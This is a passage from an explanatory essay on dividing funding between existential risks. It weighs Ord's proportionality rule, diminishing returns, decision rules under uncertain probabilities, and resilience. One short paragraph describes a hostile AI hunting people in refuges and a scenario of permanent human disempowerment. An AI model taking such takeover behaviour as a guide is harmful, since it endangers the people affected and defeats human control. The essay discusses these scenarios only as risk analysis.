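This assumes that researchers solve the easiest problems first. If they knew how much effort each problem needed and how much benefit solving it would bring, they would start with the problems that offered the most benefit per unit of effort, and returns would still be roughly logarithmic over a middle range. If they knew nothing, they might work on everything at once. Cotton-Barratt tested that case on 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last. If returns were logarithmic, the marginal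 return after 1,000 units of effort would be a fifth of the marginal return after 200. In his model it was about a quarter. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units it should have halved, but it fell only by a factor of 1.4, partly because few problems were left and each got more attention. With 200 problems it fell by a factor of 1.9, close to the predicted halving.

Real-world evidence on returns comes mostly from fields whose resources have grown exponentially. If returns are logarithmic, output in these fields should grow linearly. Cotton-Barratt cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who found this pattern in counts of first-rate scientific discoveries. Cotton-Barratt also notes that new drug approvals in the United States have been roughly linear despite exponentially rising budgets. But counts of discoveries or drugs don't measure benefit, and nobody has a comparable count of catastrophes prevented.

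The approximation is weakest at the beginning and end of a field. Cotton-Barratt mentions work by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors to a field with the total number. The relationship was logarithmic in mature fields but closer to a square root in new ones. Returns may therefore diminish more slowly in young fields such as AI safety, although the number of first-rate contributors is a rough measure of progress.

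One solution might also be worth more than all the others combined, and some people expect this of a method for aligning AI. Progress would then come in a jump rather than along a smooth curve. The funder can still assume logarithmic returns before she knows where the jump is, but only the argument about a single problem justifies that assumption.

### When returns diminish faster or slower

Logarithmic returns are a special case of a model in which a 1% increase in effort lowers the marginal return by η%. The marginal return on risk i is then k_i p_i x_i^(−η). Setting these marginal returns equal across risks makes x_i proportional to (k_i p_i)^(1/η), or to p_i^(1/η) if tractability is equal.

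With η = 1, this is Ord's rule, and a risk ten times larger gets ten times the effort. With η = 2, where returns diminish faster, it gets only about three times as much, and with η = 0.375 it gets about 460 times as much.

These multiples are easier to understand in terms of projects. If one risk is ten times larger than another, a project that cuts the larger risk by 1% does as much good as one that cuts the smaller risk by 10%, so the funder can accept much weaker projects on the larger risk. How much more the funder can spend on that risk by accepting them depends on η. If η is 2, accepting projects a tenth as effective makes room for only about three times as much spending, because there are few mediocre projects to fund. If η is 0.375, it makes room for 460 times as much.

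The figure of 0.375 comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, which used it in 2021 to model the global health programmes that GiveWell recommends. At this value, doubling the funding lowers the marginal return by 23%, compared with 50% under logarithmic returns. The table divides a budget between four of Ord's risks and assumes that all four are equally tractable and have the same η. The column for 0.5 corresponds to the square-root pattern of new fields.

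| Risk | Ord's estimate | Share if η = 2 | η = 1 | η = 0.5 | η = 0.375 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 10% | 60% | 74% | 90% | 95% |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 34% | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 6% | 0.7% | 0.009% | 0.0004% |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 0.0001% | 0.2% | 0.0007% | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |

Raising η from 1 to 2 increases the share for nuclear war about eightfold. For the same increase at η = 1, the funder would have to raise her estimate of the nuclear risk from 0.1% to 0.84%. For AI, varying the risk estimate by Ord's factor of three in either direction gives shares from 49% to 90% under logarithmic returns (η = 1), while lowering η from 2 to 0.375 raises the share from 60% to 95%. The shape of returns can therefore matter as much as the risk estimates, though far fewer people have tried to measure it.

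The extreme values of η are probably wrong for existential risks. GiveWell's figure is low because its charities can repeat the same work in new places. Berger and Favaloro (2022), in *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommended Charities in 2022*, illustrate the difference with a charity that hands out bednets and one that researches malaria treatments. The first $10 million for bednets does 1,100 times as much good as giving the same sum to people who earn $50,000 a year, and the next $10 million does 1,000 times as much. For research, the multiple falls from 2,000 to 500 because there may not be enough specialists to hire. Open Philanthropy's starting assumption was that returns are roughly logarithmic for research and advocacy, which make up much of the work on existential risk.

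There is also a reason to put η slightly above 1. A logarithmic curve removes the same number of percentage points each time effort doubles, which would eventually take the risk below zero. A more realistic assumption is that each doubling removes the same proportion of the remaining risk. If that proportion is 10%, η is about 1.15 and a risk ten times larger should get about seven times the effort.

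Different risks may also have different values of η. Suppose one has η = 0.5 and another has η = 1, and their marginal returns are equal when each receives $100 million. If only $75 million is available in total, the first risk should get a third of it. If $600 million is available, the first should get two thirds. The right proportions depend on the total budget, so a rule based only on the sizes of the risks will be wrong for at least one of these budgets.

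### Whether tractability is equal

The red-team critics of *The Precipice* complain that Ord asserts his rule without justifying it. He credits it to Cotton-Barratt in an endnote, and the critics traced it to the essay on fields of many problems. There, Cotton-Barratt only conjectures that when people know the benefits of solving each problem but not the difficulties, they should work on all the problems at once, with effort in proportion to the benefits.

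The main weakness of Ord's rule is that it assumes logarithmic returns without saying so. The missing proof matters less, because the rule follows from that assumption in a few lines. The conjecture follows in the same way for a budget that has to be divided in advance, if each problem's difficulty is spread evenly on a log scale between bounds a and b, and the ratio b/a is the same for every problem. If z dollars go to a problem worth V, the last dollar has an expected return of V / (z · ln(b/a)). Making this return equal for every problem puts z in proportion to V.

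The critics' second and more serious complaint is that Ord spends much of the book estimating how large each risk is and very little on how tractable each is, though he agrees that tractability matters. The formula weights size and tractability equally. It would not be surprising if pandemic risk were three times as tractable as AI risk, in which case Ord's top two named risks would deserve about the same effort, even though he puts the first at 3.3% and the second at 10%.

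They also think we should consider it somewhat more likely that AI is hard to make safer, because nobody has a precise account of how an AI catastrophe would happen. The science of pandemics, by contrast, is fairly well understood, and the remaining work is mostly engineering, regulation and policy. If they are right, the poor understanding that makes some risks dominate Ord's total is also a reason to give those risks less of the money.

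Poor understanding of the danger from AI doesn't by itself show that work on it is less tractable. The comparison depends on mean tractability, which greater uncertainty can raise as easily as lower. Suppose the funder thinks AI is equally likely to be a tenth as tractable as pandemics, equally tractable or ten times as tractable. Its mean tractability is then 3.7 times that of pandemics, although its median is the same. The critics need evidence that AI is likely to be less tractable, and the lack of a precise account of the danger is only weak evidence of that. A field with so many open questions may also offer easy discoveries of the kind that a mature field has already made.

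Ord does discuss tractability briefly in a note. He suggests that it may take about the same resources to change any risk's odds by a given factor. Cutting the odds by a small fraction δ lowers a risk p_i by about δ · p_i · (1 − p_i), which is largest when the risk is 50%. It might seem to follow that risks near certainty deserve little effort. But lowering one risk only helps if humanity escapes all the others, so the fall in the total is

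δ · p_i · (1 − p_i) × (1 − P)/(1 − p_i) = δ · (1 − P) · p_i

The factor 1 − p_i cancels, so if the risks are independent, the benefit of working on each one is again proportional to p_i, as in Ord's rule. A high total risk P lowers the value of working on any of them but doesn't change how those values compare.

### What a better estimate is worth when the money is split

Under the proportionality rule, any new estimate shifts some money between risks, which seemed to be what Ord's fourth step lacked. The value of the estimate depends on how much good reallocating the money does.

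Suppose the funder thinks that the risk from AI is 10% and the risk from engineered pandemics is 3.3%, and splits her budget three to one in favor of AI. If the AI risk is really 3.3%, she should have split the budget equally. With logarithmic returns, her mistake does as much damage as losing 13% of the budget. If the AI risk is really 30%, she should have put 90% into AI, and her mistake does as much damage as losing 7%.

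Now suppose she knows that the pandemic risk is 3.3% but thinks the AI risk is equally likely to be 3.3%, 10% or 30%. Learning the true AI risk before she divides the money would be worth about 5% of her budget, only slightly more than it was worth to a funder who had to choose a single risk.

Perfect knowledge is worth more when the estimates differ by orders of magnitude. In the earlier example, the pandemic risk was known to be 1%, and the AI risk was either 20% or 0.1%. The table gives the largest share of the budget worth spending on perfect knowledge.

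| Probability that the AI risk is 20% | If she must choose one risk | If she splits the money, with logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 18% |
| 0.04 | 43% | 35% |

Being able to split the money adds most to a study's value when the funder already has a clear favourite. The study that is right 80% of the time was worthless to a funder who started at 0.3 and had to choose one risk, but it has some value if she can split the money, because its result changes the proportions.

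A spreadsheet that the funder Open Philanthropy used for global health and poverty divides $2.5 billion a year between health and income programmes. The right split depends on how much a year of healthy life is worth compared with extra income. The spreadsheet assigns credences to four sets of values, which mostly differ by no more than a factor of about three. Using the average of the four achieves 98.4% of the good that perfect knowledge of the right set would allow. The same arithmetic applies to risks. If returns diminish and estimates are off by a factor of about three, a roughly correct split does nearly as well as the ideal one.

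### Backing the likeliest winner

Some people propose a different rule for a funder who expects most of the good to come from one option but doesn't know which. They say she should divide the money according to each option's chance of being the best.

Dividing a budget by each risk's chance of being the largest can go badly wrong. Suppose the funder puts pandemic risk at 1% and gives a probability of 0.3 to an AI risk of 20% and 0.7 to an AI risk of 0.1%. AI then has a 30% chance of being the larger risk, so it gets 30% of her budget under this rule. Under the proportionality rule it gets 86%, because its mean risk is 6.07%. Using the first rule here would do as much damage as losing half the budget. That rule ignores the size of the gap between the risks, and AI risk is 19 percentage points above pandemic risk when it is larger but only 0.9 points below when it is smaller.

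The two rules agree in one special case. Suppose exactly one of two dangers is real, the real one carries a 10% risk whichever it is, and the funder is 70% sure it is the first. The mean risks are then 7% and 3%, so both rules split the money 70 to 30. In other cases, the chance of being best is at most a quick substitute for the mean.

### From the world's portfolio to one budget

Ord's rule describes how the whole world should divide its effort. A single funder only adds to what others already spend, so she should not copy the ideal proportions in her own budget. If everyone together spends s_i on risk i, her next dollar reduces risk i by k_i p_i / s_i. She should fund work on the risk where this reduction is largest, until her spending brings it down to the next largest.

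Suppose a funder has $40 million to add to the $60 million that others spend on AI risk and the $140 million they spend on engineered pandemics. On Ord's estimates, and with equal tractability, the ideal split of the combined $240 million is $180 million for AI and $60 million for pandemics. Pandemics already have more than that, so all her money should go to AI. Even then, another dollar for AI would do about four times as much good as another dollar for pandemics. She should fund pandemic work only if she had more than $360 million to give.

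A smaller risk can also be the better one to fund. Ord puts the risk from AI a hundred times higher than the risk from nuclear war, but if others spend $900 million on AI and $3 million on nuclear war, an extra dollar removes three times as much nuclear risk as AI risk. A funder who accepts all of Ord's estimates can therefore reasonably give nothing to AI, the largest risk in his table.

Ord's estimates already allow for the effort he expects people to make. They therefore suit a funder making a small contribution, who can only reduce the risk that other people's work will leave, better than they suit the ideal portfolio. If governments spent far more on AI safety than Ord expected, the remaining risk would fall, and the portfolio's proportions would have to change.

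Other funders may also react to what she does. If she gives $40 million to AI and they respond by moving $40 million of their own from AI to pandemics, she has in effect paid for work on pandemics. Berger and Favaloro committed to a fixed sum for GiveWell's charities partly to avoid such problems. Berger thought that an earlier announcement of a tentative $500 million for 2022 had led some other donors to hold back. The formula should therefore use what others will spend after they learn of her plans.

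### Why catastrophes can't be judged one at a time

The derivation adds up the benefits of separate projects, which slightly misstates their combined effect. For example, eliminating Ord's 10% AI risk would cut the total risk by only about 9 percentage points, because another catastrophe would still happen in some of the cases where an AI catastrophe was prevented. Eliminating engineered pandemics would cut the total by 2.8 points on its own, or by 3.1 points if AI risk had already been eliminated. Removing each existential risk becomes slightly more valuable as the others shrink, because the people saved are more likely to survive the remaining risks.

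For catastrophes that humanity survives, the effect can be the opposite. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) studied disasters that destroy part of society's consumption. They conclude that society should sometimes choose not to avert a catastrophe even if the benefit of averting it, considered in isolation, exceeds the cost.

Their simplest example has two catastrophes that will certainly happen at a future date unless society acts. Each would halve consumption. Averting either one costs 35% of consumption both now and at that date. Welfare at each date is −1/C, where C is consumption, so a loss hurts more when people are already poor. Starting from a consumption of 1, the choices are:

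| Choice | Consumption now | Consumption later | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avert neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| Avert one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Avert both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

Society would give up as much as 40% of consumption to avert either catastrophe, so each project passes a cost-benefit test if it costs 35%. But society would give up only 60% to avert both, rather than 80%. After paying for the first project, it would pay at most 33% of what is left for the second, which is less than the price, so the best choice is to avert exactly one.

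The second catastrophe also makes the first more worth averting. If there were only one, society would give up at most 33% of its consumption to avert it. The threat of another raises this to 40%, because people who expect to be poorer value each remaining unit of consumption more. Martin and Pindyck note that this happens only when risk aversion is above a certain level, as it is in their example.

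It isn't always right to deal with the worst catastrophe first. Martin and Pindyck describe three catastrophes, of which the first has by far the largest benefit compared with its cost. If society could avert only one, it should choose the first. Averting all three would be better, but averting only the second and third would be best. The American Economic Association's *Does cost-benefit analysis apply to catastrophic events?* (2015) summarises another example, in which society should avert five of seven catastrophes. It should leave the most damaging one, a climate catastrophe that permanently cuts output by 20%, because it is relatively unlikely. The inputs are rough guesses, so the example is not an argument against climate policy.

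These results need care when applied to extinction, because the 2015 model treats every catastrophe as a loss of consumption that people survive and that others can follow. After extinction, nobody is left for a second disaster to harm. This is why removing one of Ord's risks becomes more valuable as the others shrink, while removing one of Martin and Pindyck's becomes less valuable. Martin and Pindyck (2021) later added deaths to the model in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, by converting a large loss of life into an equivalent fall in consumption. They find that society would pay 10% or more of annual consumption to avoid major pandemics.

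The costs interact whether or not anyone would survive the catastrophe. Martin and Pindyck's results come from projects large enough, alone or together, to change how rich society is. A funder with $40 million is too small to have that effect, so it can compare AI with pandemics by their marginal returns. A government considering both a $10 trillion slowdown of AI and a $1.8 trillion food stockpile has to account for it, because paying for one makes the other harder to afford. It should compare combinations of measures instead of approving every measure that looks worthwhile on its own.

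## Choosing when the probabilities cannot be trusted

A funder can put any probability into the formulas for dividing effort, however weak its basis. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay on their site AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the probability estimates for AI have too weak a basis for governments to use them at all. If they are right, governments need a way of choosing that depends less on a single probability, and decision theorists have proposed several.

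### The argument against the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government that restricts the open release of AI models must be able to justify the probability behind the policy, because the restriction imposes costs on people who may reasonably disagree with it. They contrast this with odds on a horse race, which the person offering them doesn't have to explain. They object to forecasts only as a basis for public policy, and accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. They consider three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic, and reject all three.

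One way to estimate a probability is to count similar past events. An insurer predicts a driver's accidents from those of similar drivers, and choosing a different comparison group might change the estimate by 20%. Political events are harder to classify. A Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For AI, people have tried comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these is useful for predicting whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

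Researchers can also calculate the probability from a theory. This works for asteroids, because astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to the frequency of large ones, and data from nuclear tests help show how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. The nearest equivalent for AI is to assume that a human-level system needs about as much computation as a brain. Even if that assumption were right, it would not show whether people could control the system.

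The remaining basis for trusting a forecast is the forecaster's judgement, backed by a good record on other questions. In the 2022 tournament, the 75th-percentile forecast among AI experts was at least 100 times the 25th-percentile forecast among superforecasters, and the participants' written reasons were mostly speculation that anyone might offer. A good record doesn't settle who is right, because skill on other questions may not carry over to these. For example, a record of predicting elections correctly wouldn't make someone's forecast that aliens will land within a year believable.

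Narayanan and Kapoor add that we could not tell from a forecaster's record whether they exaggerate rare events. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. If they answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that the first is better under a standard logarithmic score, and about a trillion under the Brier score, another common measure.

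They go too far in concluding that such exaggeration is undetectable. The numbers are so large because only one question in a hundred is about a rare event, and luck on all the others hides the difference. If you looked only at events to which the second forecaster gave 1%, and their true probability was one in a million, about 300 independent questions would be enough to detect the exaggeration. If 1% were right, there would be only a 5% chance that none of the 300 events happened. More seriously, a good record on 300 other rare events might not show that a forecaster is reliable about AI.

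Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the forecasts are too high. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. This is a reasonable concern. They also point out that scoring rules encourage an unsure forecaster to report the mean of her range, which may be far above her median. But a decision-maker usually needs the mean, so reporting it isn't an error.

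### The probability implied by a choice

People who decline to state a probability still have to act. Narayanan and Kapoor think restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, so they advise governments against it. They prefer policies compatible with a range of estimates. In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus asks how much restrictions would increase the risk, and what the range of estimates is. Aryeh Englander, who commented on the essay at AI Snake Oil, thought that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would make it worse. He thought a robust policy should also work if the risk is high.

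Under the assumptions in the earlier example, slowing AI down at a cost of $10 trillion was worthwhile if the risk was above 1.25%. A government that rejects the slowdown as too expensive is acting as if the risk is lower than that, whether or not it publishes an estimate.

But the choice reveals only which side of the threshold the government is on, and only if the government accepts the other assumptions. The government might also reject the slowdown because it believes it has no right to impose burdens it can't justify, which is not a belief about AI. The reply therefore shows that a government can't avoid taking a position on some thresholds, but not that any published estimate deserves trust.

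*In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, a post by Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, argues that a probability describes the balance between outcomes, not the amount of evidence. The chance of heads is 50% for a fair coin, and also for a biased coin if you don't know which side it favors. Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept this. They object to using these particular probabilities in policy, not to assigning probabilities to unique events in principle.

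Funders can also make the opposite mistake. The blog Reflective Altruism criticises what it calls the "nontrivial probability gambit", in which someone gives an implausible claim a probability such as 1% without much new evidence, then relies on the enormous stakes to make it important. A funder who can't justify a probability of 10% still needs evidence for 1%, even though it sounds modest.

### One decision under several rules

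The funder who faced a pandemic risk of 1% and an AI risk of either 20% or 0.1% may not trust her probability of 0.3 for the higher figure. Her whole budget still removes 1% of whichever risk she spends it on, and we assume for simplicity that half the money does half as much. Maximising expected value means giving everything to AI, which removes an average of 0.0607 percentage points of risk, against 0.01 for pandemics.

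**Sets of probabilities.** Instead of 0.3, she could use every probability from 0.01 to 0.6. The average benefit of AI work then ranges from 0.003 to 0.12 points. The forum post *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* defines a rule called maximality, under which she prefers one option to another only if it has the higher expected value under every probability in the set. Neither AI nor pandemic work meets this condition, so she may choose either.

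Maximality can permit an option that is never the best. Suppose a third programme removes 0.009 points if the AI risk is low and 0.012 if it is high. It beats the AI programme when the probability of high risk is 0.01 and the pandemic programme when that probability is 0.6. Maximality therefore permits it, because neither programme beats it at every probability, even though at least one of them is better at each probability. A stricter rule, E-admissibility, excludes it by requiring an option to be best under at least one probability in the set. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues compare both rules with a cautious one, Γ-maximin (gamma-maximin), in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*. All three rules reduce to maximising expected value when the set contains only one probability.

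Γ-maximin selects the option with the highest worst-case average, so she funds work on pandemics. If 0.3 was right after all, she loses 84% of the benefit she could have had. *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) also discusses the optimistic opposite, Γ-maximax, under which she would fund work on AI. The cautious answer depends entirely on the bottom of her range, which is just as hard to defend as the single probability she didn't trust. If she raised it from 0.01 to 0.05, AI would be better under every probability in the set.

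A very wide set can also make learning impossible. Suppose she finds evidence that is ten times as likely if the AI risk is 20%. Her range moves from 0.01–0.6 to about 0.09–0.94, and AI becomes the better choice throughout. But if she had started with every probability from 0 to 1, the same evidence would have left her range unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* calls this problem belief inertia. For someone who claims total ignorance, no study of the kind discussed earlier would be worth funding.

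Cautious rules can also fail when a funder judges projects one at a time. In an example from the philosopher Adam Elga, one bet on a coin of unknown bias loses $10 if the coin lands heads and wins $15 if it lands tails. A second bet does the reverse. A cautious person might refuse each bet, although accepting both guarantees a profit of $5. Philosophers disagree about whether a good rule must forbid refusing both. A funder can reduce the risk of this mistake by jointly considering grants that would be useful under opposite assumptions about AI.

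**Robust decision making.** Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation developed a method that tests options against many possible futures. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, describe how David Robalino and Lempert used it to compare a carbon tax, a subsidy for clean technology and a combination of the two:

1. They built a computer model of how people choose energy sources.
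2. They used data and theory to limit each uncertain input to a plausible range, then searched the combinations for a representative set of 1,611 futures.
3. They identified the five inputs that mattered most to the decision.
4. They compared how far each policy fell short of the best one in each future.
5. They searched the full range of inputs for cases where their recommendation failed.

The combined policy could do better than the tax alone if people's preferences differed and either the technology became cheaper with scale or people learned by adopting it. Analysts can also use the failures to design better options. *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, gives the example of flood defences, where early analysis might suggest a new arrangement of walls.

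The method usually comes with a rule called robust satisficing. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) defines it as deciding what outcome is good enough, then choosing the option that achieves it in the widest set of circumstances. Suppose the funder wants at least half of the best achievable result, whether the AI risk is high or low. Funding only AI achieves a tenth of the best result if the risk is low, and funding only pandemics achieves a twentieth if it is high. To meet her standard in both cases, she has to give AI between 47% and 56% of the budget. An even split loses 42% of the benefit if 0.3 was right. The choice also depends on her standard, because no split would achieve 60% of the best result in both cases.

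Mogensen and Thorstad worry that measuring robustness may reintroduce probabilities, though they think there may be an answer. Suppose the funder divides the low-risk case into nine slightly different models, keeps the high-risk case as one, and looks for an option that does well in most of the ten. Funding only pandemic work now does well in nine of them. By counting models, she has in effect given the high AI risk a probability of 10%.

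She could **minimise her largest possible regret**, where regret is the gap between what she achieves and the most she could have achieved. Funding only AI has a regret of 0.009 points if the AI risk is low, and funding only pandemics has a regret of 0.19 points if it is high. Putting 95% of her funding into AI minimises the largest possible regret, and gives up only 4% of the benefit if 0.3 was right. But the rule ignores how likely each case is. She would still put 95% into AI if she thought the 20% figure had a one in a million chance of being right, so she would have to decide which possibilities are too remote to include.

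Under **worldview diversification**, a funder puts substantial resources behind each worldview she finds plausible. A worldview is a set of debatable beliefs and values that favours a particular kind of giving. Holden Karnofsky set out this approach in 2016, and Open Philanthropy has used it. In the example here, dividing the budget by credence again gives AI only 30%, so she loses 58% of the benefit if 0.3 was right.

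Diminishing returns are not the only reason to diversify. One worldview might give great weight to animals and another to future generations, with no agreed way to convert one benefit into the other, so dividing the money is a kind of fair bargain between them. Diversifying also preserves expertise in several fields in case the funder changes her mind. The bargaining argument is weaker when choosing among existential risks, because people on both sides want to reduce existential risk and disagree only about a fact.

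| Rule | Share for AI | Points removed if AI risk is 0.1% | Points removed if AI risk is 20% | Benefit lost if 0.3 was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 100% | 0.0010 | 0.200 | None |
| Minimising regret | 95% | 0.0014 | 0.191 | 4% |
| Robust satisficing (even split) | 50% | 0.0055 | 0.105 | 42% |
| Worldviews, by credence | 30% | 0.0073 | 0.067 | 58% |
| Γ-maximin | 0% | 0.0100 | 0.010 | 84% |

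As before, moving money from AI to pandemics removes more risk on average only if the 20% figure has a probability below about 4.5%. She may distrust the probability of 0.3 and still be fairly sure that the right probability is above 4.5%. In that case, none of these rules improves on giving the money to AI.

### Losses with no finite average

Under the "dismal theorem" that the economist Martin Weitzman published in 2009, the expected loss from a catastrophe such as extreme climate change can be infinite, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis gives no usable answer. The result holds only if the distribution of losses is heavy-tailed, which he argued could happen because people have to infer the chance of extreme outcomes from limited data. It also requires a measure of welfare in which an extra unit of consumption becomes infinitely valuable as consumption approaches zero.

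A simplified example shows how these combine. Let C be future consumption as a fraction of today's, and let welfare be −1/C, as in Martin and Pindyck's example. Suppose the chance that consumption falls below any fraction c is equal to c, so there is a 10% chance of losing more than 90% and a 1% chance of losing more than 99%. Expected welfare is then

E[−1/C] = −∫₀¹ (1/c) dc = −∞

Each further tenfold fall in consumption is ten times less likely but ten times as bad, so each subtracts the same amount, about 2.3, from expected welfare. Without a limit on how far consumption can fall, these losses add up indefinitely. Expected welfare is −7.9 if consumption can't fall below a thousandth of today's level, and −14.8 if it can't fall below a millionth. Weitzman accepted that some limit must exist, but worried that the answer would depend heavily on where analysts put it.

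William Nordhaus, another economist who works on climate change, replied that the theorem holds only in special cases, where the tail is heavy enough and the aversion to very low consumption is strong enough. In the example, if the chance of falling below c were c² instead of c, expected welfare would be only −2. Nordhaus also objected that the welfare assumption implies society would pay almost anything to remove a vanishingly small chance of near-zero consumption, which is not how people treat other remote dangers.

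The theorem is about how severe a loss might be, so it doesn't apply to uncertainty about the probability of extinction. A probability can't exceed 1, so if the loss from extinction is finite, the expected loss is finite too. A funder would get an infinite expected loss only by deciding that extinction is infinitely bad, which is an ethical judgement that no data about AI could settle.

Treating extinction as infinitely bad would not help her set priorities either. Tarsney (2019) points out in *Exceeding Expectations* that expected-value reasoning treats two chances of an infinite payoff as equally good, even if one chance is far larger. AI safety and pandemic preparedness would then tie, however much the risks differed.

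Enormous finite stakes cause a related difficulty, because they can make a minuscule probability outweigh everything else. Tarsney suggests relying on stochastic dominance, under which one option beats another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching any given level of value and a better chance of reaching some levels. He shows that when people are sufficiently unsure how much value the world contains regardless of their choice, this rule supports most ordinary expected-value judgements without requiring people to gamble on tiny probabilities. His example of a tiny probability is around 10⁻³⁰. Every risk in Ord's table is far more likely than that, though a single donor's chance of preventing a catastrophe is much smaller than the risk itself.

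### General resilience

Some measures help after several kinds of disaster, so a funder can support them without being sure which disaster is most likely. Barrett's food stockpile is one example. David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce have studied foods, such as mushrooms grown on wood and bacteria fed on natural gas, that people could produce without much sunlight after a nuclear war, an asteroid impact or a supervolcanic eruption. Refuges could protect a small group, and stores of seeds, tools and technical knowledge could help survivors rebuild.

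An existential risk can be expressed as the chance of a global catastrophe multiplied by the chance that humanity never recovers from it. Prevention lowers the first number and resilience lowers the second, and halving either one halves the risk. Resilience is useful because the same work can improve the chance of recovery from many dangers at once.

The case for resilience still depends on how the risks are ranked. Suppose a resilience programme removed 10% of every risk in Ord's table from nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage, asteroids, volcanoes and pandemics, but did nothing about AI. Total existential risk would fall by about 0.37 percentage points, as much as if 3.7% of AI risk were removed. But engineered pandemics account for nine tenths of this reduction. If the programme only produced food, and did nothing against disease, the benefit would fall to 0.03 points.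 A funder who wants resilience to compete with AI safety therefore has to believe that engineered pandemics are a serious risk and that resilience works against them.

Resilience helps least against dangers that leave nobody able to recover. A hostile AI system might search for people in refuges, or remain in control for as long as they stayed inside. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes extinction and the collapse of civilisation from permanent disempowerment, in which people survive, perhaps in comfort, but lose any realistic way to regain control. Stored food would not prevent disempowerment. Survivors who rebuilt after a collapse might also face the same dangerous technologies again.

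Narayanan and Kapoor recommend a broader kind of resilience in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They want governments to adopt "no regret" policies that would help whether or not AI becomes dangerously powerful, including early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They also favour measures such as open model releases. They admit that these could make a superintelligent system harder to control, and advise governments to pursue them cautiously for now.

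Those measures don't pass their own test of being at least harmless if the main assumptions are wrong. Recommending them makes sense only if superintelligence is unlikely enough for the benefits to outweigh the danger, and deciding whether it is requires a rough judgement of probability. The "no regret" policies do pass, but they still cost money, so a government has to compare them with other ways of spending it.

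### Spending that doesn't need a precise estimate

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies the United States spending much more to prevent catastrophes, even if it gives no weight to future generations. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Combining Ord's estimates for AI and engineered pandemics with his 5% for a full-scale nuclear war gives about 17% over a century, or 1.85% per decade. This implies that the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

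They propose a package that includes AI safety research, better protective equipment and vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, and nuclear arms control. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to reduce the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. Their calculation then runs as follows:

- A 0.1-point reduction lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points, which saves 181,500 of 330 million lives on average.
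- At $7 million per life, the lowest figure that the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion.
- If the whole benefit arrives after ten years and the government discounts it at 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

About $510 billion of this goes to people already alive, so the package's benefits exceed its cost even if only their interests count. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic. With that figure, a higher value per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

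If the package removes a fixed proportion of the risk, the cautious version of the argument fails once the true risk is more than 1.6 times lower than Shulman and Thornley assume. The generous version still holds with a 20-fold overestimate, but not with the 3,000-fold one in titotal's simulation. The size of the reduction is also a judgement, which Shulman and Thornley defend by asking readers to imagine many worlds like ours and consider whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. The 5% for nuclear war may also be too high, since many such wars might kill fewer than five billion people.

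Part of the case for spending remains even if a government follows Narayanan and Kapoor and ignores the AI estimate. The other two dangers pose a risk of about 0.8% per decade. On the cautious assumptions, a $400 billion package aimed at them would have to remove 7.6% of that risk to break even, compared with 3.3% when AI is included. A smaller package would have to remove proportionally less.

Shulman and Thornley also think that going far beyond what cost-benefit analysis supports would add little safety, partly because safety measures overlap. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread and a 10% chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. If safer laboratories halve the first chance, the total risk falls by half a percentage point. If an early-warning system has already halved the second chance, the same laboratories reduce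 the risk by only a quarter of a point.

The case based on present lives does not cover refuges, because they would save few of the people alive today. Shulman and Thornley suggest that governments should spend as much on them as citizens are willing to pay for the sake of humanity's future. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 each a year, the total would be $1.65 billion a year.

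## Applying the method to AI, pandemics and other causes

A funder who accepts rough probabilities, even cautiously, can apply the whole method to AI, engineered pandemics, nuclear war and natural hazards other than disease. She starts with Ord's estimates and the medians from the 2022 tournament, and divides her money in proportion to each risk, as Ord's rule requires.

| Risk | Ord | Share | Super-forecasters | Share | Domain experts | Share |
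|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 74% | 0.38% | 81% | 3% | 66% |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 25% | 0.01% | 2% | 1% | 22% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.074% | 16% | 0.55% | 12% |
| Natural hazards | 0.01% | 0.07% | 0.0043% | 0.9% | 0.0043% | 0.1% |

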